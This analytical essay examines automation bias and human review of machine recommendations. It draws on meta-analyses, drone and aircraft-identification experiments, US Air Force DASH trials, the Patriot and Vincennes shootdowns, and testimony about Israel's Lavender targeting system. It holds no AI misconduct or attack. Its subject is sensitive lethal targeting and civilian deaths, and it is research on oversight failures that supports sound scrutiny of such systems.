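There is far more evidence on overall performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their comparison for generative AI only, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Only 171 of the results included AI working alone, so the second figure is based on far fewer results.

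Almost none of these papers were in the earlier analysis, which makes the agreement between the two analyses more impressive. The results still call for caution because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so its results probably apply more to models from a year or two ago than to the latest ones. It measures performance across all cases, so it does not show what share of wrong answers people caught.

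The 2024 analysis found that it made no significant difference whether the software explained its advice, while the 2026 analysis found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and may partly explain the disagreement. Most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions had been right. Explanations were associated with better joint results when participants received this feedback and worse results when they did not. Without feedback, a person may have no way to learn which explanations to believe. Because this pattern comes from comparing different experiments, the researchers want new ones that vary the feedback directly.

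### How far the results carry over

Doctors with long experience made the same kinds of error as students, so the use of students in some experiments is not a serious problem. How often reviewers make these errors in real work is much less certain, because nobody's health depended on the answers in these experiments. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and the pathologists were unpaid volunteers who were given no clinical background for any image. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that the pathologists may have worked less diligently than in their daily practice. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, or more afraid to overrule the software.

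The experimenters also set how often the software was wrong, or chose material on which it often would be. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events, the mammography suggestions were wrong on 12 of 40, and the pathologists' program was highly accurate on only about half of the images. A system that erred this often in daily use would probably lose its users' trust. When a system errs less often, its users may miss a larger share of its errors, as radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare.

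The laboratory experiments also made errors easier to detect than they can be in practice. An experimenter who wants to measure detection has to make the error detectable, but an insurer's medical director with no patient record to read may have no way to detect one.

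## Experiments with simulated strikes and official casework

In experiments that imitate military targeting, how readily people defer to a machine varies widely. In one, participants dropped their own judgment in most of the cases where a robot contradicted it. In another, military cadets seldom followed wrong advice. Much of the difference is probably because the cadets could still check the evidence after receiving the advice, while participants in the robot experiment could not.

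### Firing on a robot's advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 undergraduates play the operator of an armed drone. The researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. At each of 12 destinations, the participant saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said from memory which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

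The robot warned participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its answers were random. It contradicted them half the time, whether they were right or wrong, and they reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of those cases. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but after a contradiction only 53.8 percent of their final answers were right. In a second experiment, conducted online with 423 American adults, participants reversed themselves in 67.3 percent of cases and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy fell in both experiments because most first answers were right, so the robot was usually wrong when it contradicted them.

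The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed their decisions in 67.9 percent of cases when an animated humanoid disagreed, and in 65.1 percent when a plain machine showed its verdict in a text box, which is closer to real targeting software.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and participants who thought the robot more intelligent did change their answers more often. But changing their answers was not clearly unreasonable, because the symbols had disappeared and participants could not check them again. Participants rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100, and the online group thought the robot was better at the task than they were. They never learned whether an answer was right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people do when they lack information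 than of whether they neglect information they have. It also had no human adviser for comparison, and some participants might have deferred to anyone.

Participants who first identified the people as civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who first identified them as enemies. If soldiers share this reluctance, advice from software would be less likely to persuade them to strike than to persuade them not to. The researchers say that the task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants had unlimited time to answer, so the results do not show how time pressure would affect their decisions.

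### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

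The researchers expected a little knowledge of AI to be riskier than none. They estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after its advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. They link the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

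The curve is only indirect evidence of automation bias, because it counts good and bad changes together. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 right in five practice rounds without a time limit, barely better than guessing, so they had little to lose by following advice.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they analysed right and wrong advice separately, using the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

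When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 percent) and the public 18.2 percent of the time (15.0 to 21.3 percent), after adjusting for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. These estimates understate how often people abandoned a right answer, because some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and could not switch to its answer. If each group was as accurate as it was during practice (77 percent for the cadets and 52 percent for the public), the cadets gave up roughly 11 percent of their right answers and the public 35 percent.

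Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have made the cadets more discerning. But West Point also selects its students, and the public answered three years before the cadets did, which could also explain the difference. Even highly trained users such as pilots can show automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on the design of Airbus and Boeing aircraft to argue that interfaces contribute to it.

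The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still being tested. This was a sensible response to the description, but the advisers described as extensively tested were no more accurate than the others. An army that certifies a system may likewise make its officers less watchful, whether or not the system deserves certification.

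The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The figures only weakly support that conclusion, because the researchers seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, leaving no advice to reject. Under the experiment's design, an AI would have advised the cadets in about 520 of their easier rounds, and the researchers calculated their percentages from 516.

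### Redirecting missiles

Focusing on military uses, Cummings (2006) argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision-support systems are particularly prone to ethical problems of automation and accountability. Some of the evidence comes from designs for the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight.

When a new target appears, the controller must choose which missile to send. In the interface that Cummings describes, one screen shows every missile and target on a map, with a bar that shows each missile's time of impact and remaining fuel. The other screen helps the controller choose. Software could list the suitable missiles, recommend one, or redirect one unless the controller objected.

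In tests of a simple version of such an aid, more automation did not necessarily improve controllers' performance and could encourage automation bias. Related research on people supervising several drones at once found signs of automation bias among operators who were "on the loop", meaning that the software acted unless they stepped in.

Decision time is hard to interpret in tests like these. A controller may accept a recommendation quickly because the display made the best missile obvious, or because they never compared the recommended missile with the others, and a designer who measures only speed will count both as success.

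### The US Air Force's DASH trials

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has held a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Over about two weeks, software developers build tools for the crews who direct air battles, and the crews try them in simulated combat. The Air Force has published these initial results:

| Trial | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Crews with software decided seven times as fast | Software made about as many errors as people |
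| DASH 2, summer 2025 | About 8 seconds for software, 16 minutes for crews | Software about as accurate as people |
| DASH 3, later in 2025 | Under 1 minute for software, about 19 minutes for people | 97% of the best software's options were viable, 48% of people's |

The gains in speed are too large to doubt, but the comparisons of quality need more care. Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) explains that crews in DASH 1 first worked without the software and then used it in similar scenarios. Practice may therefore account for part of their improvement. The DASH 3 figures, from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, compare the best software with typical human performance.

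Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the series, told The War Zone that some of the plans in DASH 2 were not viable (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). He gave the example of software that paired a heat-seeking weapon with a target without allowing for cloud. A crew member who knows the forecast can catch this error quickly. In DASH 3 the organisers had to introduce bad weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it. The 97 percent figure may therefore provide little evidence about mistakes of this kind.

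The published results show how good the software's and people's plans were, but not how often people spotted bad ones. People who produce a viable plan only 48 percent of the time might still recognise a bad one, since criticising a plan is often easier than making one. The Air Force could test this by planting bad plans among the good ones that people review.

A lieutenant who took part in DASH 3 told Henley that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this had made the lieutenant trust it more. That trust is reasonable if the user then fixes the other 20 percent, but it becomes dangerous when the user is too rushed to do so.

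Software can also produce more options than anyone could review. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions at 20 seconds each would take about 33 hours. A commander needs only one good solution per problem, but a person or program must then choose which ones the commander sees.

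DASH 2 also left out target identification, the most important step for civilians. Its crews chose weapons for targets that someone had already identified, and a tactically valid plan can still destroy the wrong building. If faster planning shortens the time between identification and strike, it leaves less time for anyone to notice a misidentified target.

The Air Force continued the trials in 2026. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reports that the Air Force saw faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in a related experiment. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a crew of Air Force and Space Force members under a Space Force officer. The head of the Air Force's research team said that good software can free an operator's mental capacity. Crews could use that capacity to check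 each recommendation more thoroughly or to process more of them, depending on what their commanders ask for.

### Official casework

Civilian officials use decision-support systems too. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) compared how people responded to advice from an algorithm and to equivalent advice from a human expert. They found no general automation bias, meaning that people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. But people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the group the person in the case belonged to, which they called selective adherence.

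The effect did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants. They ran this version shortly after a Dutch scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families receiving childcare benefits, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials may become less fair as they forget the scandal.

An average detection rate would conceal selective adherence. Suppose a reviewer rejects 60 percent of the wrong flags against one group and 20 percent of those against another. If both groups have the same number of wrong flags, the average detection rate is 40 percent, even though the reviewer misses 80 percent of the wrong flags against the second group. To detect this difference, an organisation that tests its reviewers with planted errors would have to vary the people in the cases as well as the errors.

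Some evidence from real work is encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score that was sometimes wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They evidently used some of the other information they had about each case.

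None of these researchers tested insurers' medical directors, and no experiment described so far included an employer that saves money when a wrong recommendation stands.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is about how to define automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for deference to a machine beyond what people show a human expert, while Holbrook and colleagues counted any deference to a machine whose advice was random. The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so by the stricter definition they showed little automation bias, even though they sometimes followed wrong advice. The distinction doesn't matter to the person harmed by a wrong flag, but it does affect the remedy, because replacing the software with a human adviser would not help a reviewer who defers to people just as readily.

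According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the type of task and the level of automation indicate whether people are more likely to rely on an algorithm too much or too little. People seem especially wary of moral advice from machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, participants with a robot adviser frequently questioned its moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly.

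Those were participants' own accounts, which can be wrong even when sincere, as when Mosier's pilots remembered evidence that was never there. The wariness may also offer less protection than it seems to. Targeting software usually reports that a man is probably a fighter, not that killing him is justified. An officer who would never take moral advice from a computer may still accept that report as fact and base the moral decision on it.

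The cadets are the closest comparison to officers. Their results suggest that skilled people who can see the evidence can resist most wrong advice, even with only seconds to decide. But each cadet judged ten aircraft alone, with no quota and no superior waiting for an answer. Kahn and colleagues point out that soldiers could be under standing orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An experiment on individual judgment would not detect the effect of such an order.

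## Inquiries into fatal errors with fast air defence systems

Experiments on individual judgment leave out the training, orders and danger that shape what soldiers do. Accident inquiries take these into account because investigators reconstruct what a real crew did. Investigators can also have unusually good records. After an American cruiser shot down an airliner in 1988, they could compare the crew's testimony with data tapes showing what the consoles displayed and which buttons the operators pressed. Armies rarely publish anything similar about newer targeting software.

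The cases below come from air defence, where crews have worked with highly automated weapons for decades. These crews have a better reason to hurry than an analyst with a list of suspected militants, because the object they are tracking may be about to kill them. But like any reviewer, they must decide whether to act on a computer's output.

### The British Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

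The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The computer had classified the Tornado as this kind of missile because the aircraft's flight path matched the computer's criteria as it began to descend. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

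The crew could check little else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. They also lacked the codes for the unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Their encrypted IFF worked, but the Tornado's did not, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The board thought having the codes would have made the accident less likely, although a power failure might have prevented an unencrypted reply too.

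The board criticised the computer's criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only the threat from Iraq. It also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

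Automation bias explains only part of this accident. The crew made the one independent check available to them, but a fault in the aircraft made the result misleading. Their other option was to wait, which their training discouraged.

### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before a Patriot fired. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how they arranged this and why it failed. He writes that the system needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

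On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. In Hawley's reconstruction, the interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004) names the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White.

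The commanders had made firing depend on a person's approval again, but the action that prepared the weapon also approved the shot. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure, so he unknowingly approved a strike he had the power to refuse.

### Why the crews trusted Patriot

Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the screen would be a real threat. Patriot operates lower, among friendly aircraft. The Army at first advised crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991. It then reduced its crews' training and experience. Training was mostly drills, which prepared operators for situations they had already seen. In an email after the losses, a general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes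 of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley had warned the Army about this in 1992, so he has some interest in showing that he was right. But the British board also criticised the training, as did the US Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary. The panel found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and that the system worked largely automatically. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot crews engaged only nine enemy missiles.

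With so many friendly aircraft flying, a large share of the alarms from even a very accurate classifier will be false. If it mistook one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would raise about ten false alarms, slightly more than the number of real missiles. An operator who had learned in training that nearly every alarm was real would trust the alarms far too much.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship shot it down about seven minutes later, killing 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry and reported his findings in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the flight from first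 detection to impact.

| Time (GMT) | Aircraft according to the tapes | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet | Detected it soon after take-off |
| 06:50 | Climbing | Identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | About 29 miles away at 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles away, passing 10,000 feet | The captain held fire |
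| After 06:53:45 | Inside 15 miles, above 11,000 feet | An operator reported that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles away, above 12,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles away at 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit it |

The crew made two separate errors. The first began when an operator picked up an IFF code that Iranian F-14s used, although the airliner was sending only a civilian code. He had selected the airliner on his screen, but the area from which his equipment read IFF codes did not move with the airliner automatically. That area stayed at the airport for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft on the ground there may have sent the code.

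The second error, the report that the aircraft was descending, is harder to explain because the operator's console showed it climbing. Fogarty suggested that the operator might have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or called out the range and been misheard. The Navy medical experts who advised the inquiry raised another possibility, "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but they may not have reached this conclusion independently.

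The captain's air warfare adviser passed the report on without checking it, though a glance at his console would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large screen that did not show altitude. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft. During that time, the ship also had a jammed gun and was turning sharply at 30 knots.

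Several witnesses remembered the aircraft diving at the ship, and without the tapes the investigators might have believed them. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the tapes show that the airliner was at that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea. The supervisor seems to have been sincere, like Mosier's pilots.

The crew of a second American ship, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft. One person aboard recalled judging it no threat to the Sides, and another thought it was carrying pilgrims. The crew of the Sides were not in the gun battle, which fits the view that stress contributed to the error. But the aircraft was not heading for them either, so they had less reason to be afraid.

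The officers who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the adviser's last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that report was unlikely to have decided the outcome. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, and the ship's sensors had never ruled out an F-14. Fogarty wrote that if the captain had relied only on the combat system's data, he might not have fired.

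### People, time and automation

The Patriot and Aegis computers gave their crews different kinds of information, so it is too simple to say that the Patriot crew trusted a machine too much and the Vincennes crew trusted one too little. Patriot's computer classified an object as an anti-radiation missile, while Aegis measured an object's altitude as 12,000 feet. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever claimed that Aegis could identify a type of aircraft, so the F-14 label was the crew's own. A crew can reasonably rely more on a measured altitude than on a computer's inference about what an object is. Software that flags a man as a probable militant also produces an inference, even if the phone records it uses are accurate.

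Both crews also treated silence as a sign of hostility, a test that misidentifies any harmless aircraft that cannot hear or answer a challenge. The Tornado could not reply because of a fault. The Vincennes and other ships repeatedly warned the airliner by radio, but Fogarty thought its pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency.

Extra people helped little on the Vincennes because they repeated one another's reports instead of reading the altitude themselves. A link to headquarters, however, might have saved the Tornado by giving the Patriot crew information that their own screen lacked.

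Extra time would probably have saved the Tornado even if the firing crew had done nothing with it, because the computer was about to correct itself. The captain of the Vincennes did wait when his adviser asked to fire on an aircraft 20 miles away, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Over the next minute and a half, the information reaching him got worse as the aircraft approached the distance at which he believed he had to act. Waiting did not help because nobody used the time to check the aircraft's altitude.

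The cases do not support a general rule for or against automation. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the Vincennes's large screen and making the IFF equipment follow a selected aircraft, which would both give the computer more to do. For Patriot, the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. These recommendations are compatible, since better displays help people judge. Hawley adds that operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack, which requires a high level of automation.

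*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report by Americans for Responsible Innovation that cites Patriot and Aegis as precedents for AI weapons, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use. Aegis's large screen, which did not show altitude, and Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode support this. The Army did change its firing procedure within days of the loss of the Tornado, but it had to build the new safeguard around the old automatic mode, and that mode caused the safeguard to fail.

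### Errors that no inquiry examined

Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft in 2003, so 18 percent of their targets were wrong. Calculating the share of errors they caught also requires the number of false alarms on which they did not fire, which accident inquiries leave out. That share would be 98 percent if there were 98 such alarms and zero if there were none. The Defense Science Board's published summary does not give the number, and its full report is secret. Hawley mentions reports of close calls in 1991, but these are anecdotes.

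Investigators know the outcome, which can make a warning sign look more obvious than it was. They also may not be independent. Fogarty worked for the regional command whose task force had approved the Vincennes's decision to fire, and he concluded that the approval was correct.

### Punishment and reform

The Tornado crew had followed their rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), from the US military's media service DVIDS, reports that American investigators found no negligence. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he could have called off the missile after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and an example of hindsight bias. He does not say whether the officer received the reprimand.

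Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct aboard the Vincennes, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that a commander was criticized for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. A memo in the Department of Defense report shows that the defense secretary had one officer's administrative censure withdrawn. Crist ordered a correction to guidance under which ships labelled every aircraft from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy".

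Britain set out to check every aircraft's IFF after take-off and to have the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every type of IFF failure. In Iraq, the US Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. After that, the units did not fire at anything, friendly or hostile. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the new rule would have left troops exposed if Iraq had launched more missiles.

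The Army now teaches Patriot operators that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the training was not much longer than before, and that operators still did not stay in the job long enough to master it. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

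## Testimony about target approval in Gaza

Most of what outsiders know about how Israeli officers approved targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 comes from soldiers who spoke anonymously to journalists. The Israeli military disputes much of it, and there are no public data tapes for these strikes like those from the Vincennes.

The debate began with two reports by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* appeared in November 2023 and drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, some of whom knew the work mainly from earlier operations. Abraham's report on Lavender followed in April 2024. His six sources were all intelligence officers who had served during the war and worked with AI that generated targets.

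### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that an AI-assisted unit produced 100 targets a day during the May 2021 operation in Gaza, where the army had at times produced 50 a year. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these were proposals, not strikes. The number of targets the army attacked also rose, from about 136 a day in the 2021 operation (1,500 in 11 days) to about 429 a day at the start of the 2023 war (15,000 in the first 35 days).

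A member of the unit told +972 Magazine that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target, and felt judged by how many they produced. A former officer said a person would look over each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

Longer review might not have stopped these strikes. The army classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days as "power targets", which include high-rises and public buildings. Three sources who had worked on such targets said the aim was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. Another said the army could always find a floor with some link to Hamas. If so, a reviewer who looked for such a link would find one and approve the strike. The air force's chief of staff said all of these attacks had a legitimate military target.

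### How Lavender marked people

Before the war, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Officers had to confirm the person's role, find his house and establish when he was there. Several people discussed each target and a legal adviser approved it, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which relays the Guardian's version of the testimony. After 7 October, the army allowed the bombing of any member of Hamas's military wing at home. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it used Lavender to find them.

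Almost everyone in Gaza has a Lavender score, which runs from 1 to 100 and reflects how closely they resemble known militants. In the interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who co-wrote a 2026 paper on Lavender, describes its method as positive-unlabelled learning. This method learns from confirmed examples of one group, here militants, and from a much larger unclassified population.

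Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked civilians who resembled militants, including police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people who used a militant's old phone. One source, who had worked with the team that trained the system, said that the training examples of militants included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

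Officers also changed the score that made someone a target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold because their superiors kept shouting for more. Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but B. said the number changed all the time with the definition of a Hamas operative, and that when the definition was broad, the system also marked civil defence staff and police officers.

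The reported error rate of 10 percent comes from an internal check. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that it had classified 90 percent of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's flags without looking at the reasons for them or the raw intelligence.

Random sampling was a sensible way to test the system. If the sample contained 300 people, chance could have moved the result by only three or four percentage points. But the result applies only to the threshold in force at the time, and a lower threshold normally lets in more errors, so the 10 percent error rate cannot be applied to all 37,000 people Lavender marked. The staff tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, and under a loose definition of affiliation, a police officer could count as a correct flag.

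### What the 20 seconds covered

The 20-second figure comes from B. alone, although other sources also described a minimal check. B. said officers examined Lavender's flags more thoroughly at first, but stopped once they saw it was usually right. From then on they only confirmed that the target was male, for instance by listening to his voice. Hamas has no women in its military wing, so a woman's voice meant the system was wrong.

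Twenty seconds is enough to recognise that a voice is male, but this check would miss most of Lavender's mistakes. According to B., most of them arose because a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man.

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. This is only an illustration, because officers did not review every name in this way. At ten minutes each, they would take about 6,200 hours, or ten days for 50 people on 12-hour shifts. Kochavi had said that the targeting unit contained hundreds of officers and soldiers, so the army probably had enough people to spend longer on each name, though not to follow the full pre-war procedure for everyone.

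B. checked dozens of names a day. At his pace, fifty would have taken 17 minutes, so the number of names does not explain why he spent so little time on each. Another source defended the practice, saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and that the army was willing to accept the errors.

The 20 seconds B. described was the time it took to approve a name, though people often repeat it as the time it took to approve a strike. He said permission to bomb still depended on an examination of the expected harm to civilians. An officer also had to know where the target was, and somebody had to choose a bomb.

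To find targets, the army used tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?". It followed thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them seemed to have entered his home. The sources said the army preferred to strike people at home because they were easier to find there. One officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

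The program could be wrong about who was at home. A soldier in *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, described a strike on an apartment whose target had gone out and left his phone behind. The target's two young daughters were there, and the soldier said both died, according to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026). WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) adds that the army also used what children said to confirm that their fathers were home.

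TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, a second-hand account of a Washington Post investigation, describes a later check in which the army obtained photographs of people inside their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with suspects in Lavender's database. This check might have revealed that someone other than the suspect had the phone, but it could not show that Lavender had given the suspect the wrong score.

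The estimates of civilian deaths also had errors. In one case that TRT World describes, software helped decide whether to bomb 50 buildings in northern Gaza by counting the active phones in the area. If less than a quarter of the population seemed to remain, the software cleared the attack. It did not allow for children without phones, switched-off phones, or poor signal, all of which make an area look emptier than it is.

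Abraham's sources said officers compared such estimates with a set limit. Two said the limit was 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said it was 15 in the first week, fell to five, and then rose again. None of the later steps the sources described required anyone to ask again whether the man was a militant.

### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" and not a list of confirmed targets. The IDF denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It accused Hamas of placing fighters and weapons among civilians, as Abraham's sources also did.

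The two accounts differ at every step:

| Decision | Abraham's sources, on junior suspects | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the name | An officer confirms that the target is male | An analyst must examine each target independently |
| Weighing civilian harm | A fixed limit applies to all junior suspects | Procedures require a separate assessment for each target |
| Choosing the bomb | Usually unguided, to save expensive bombs | The military chooses a proper munition for the target, and most are precision-guided |

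Some of these statements are compatible. The military could have used guided bombs for most strikes and unguided ones for junior suspects. Officers could also have skipped an independent examination that its directives required. Much of the military's reply describes what the directives require, while the sources describe what they themselves did.

The military's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant is harder to accept. In 2023 the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University, and Abraham obtained a recording and the slides. The officer described a system that rated people by their resemblance to known militants, and said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He also said people made the final decisions. The military first used this system in 2021, and Abraham writes that Lavender was new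 in this war, so they may be different systems. Even so, the lecture is evidence that the military has used such a system, and this evidence does not depend on anonymous sources.

*‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* (JNS, 2026) gives a military source's fuller account of the approval process. According to the source, analysts compile the intelligence, and an officer who is not an analyst verifies it and decides whether to send it to the targeting staff. Other people plan the strike. Lawyers review both the intelligence and the plan, and a commander approves the strike, rejects it or sends it back. New information can still change the decision after that.

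If the military followed this process for everyone Lavender marked, at least two more people could have caught a wrong name. Abraham's sources said that for junior suspects, the only human check on Lavender's output was confirming the target's sex.

The JNS source also argued that the soldiers in *NAZA* had mostly seen only the first stage. This is a good objection to an intelligence officer's account of how a lawyer or commander reasoned, but a much weaker one to B.'s account of his own check, which was part of the intelligence work. And one of Abraham's sources said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes.

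### Permissive rules and automation bias

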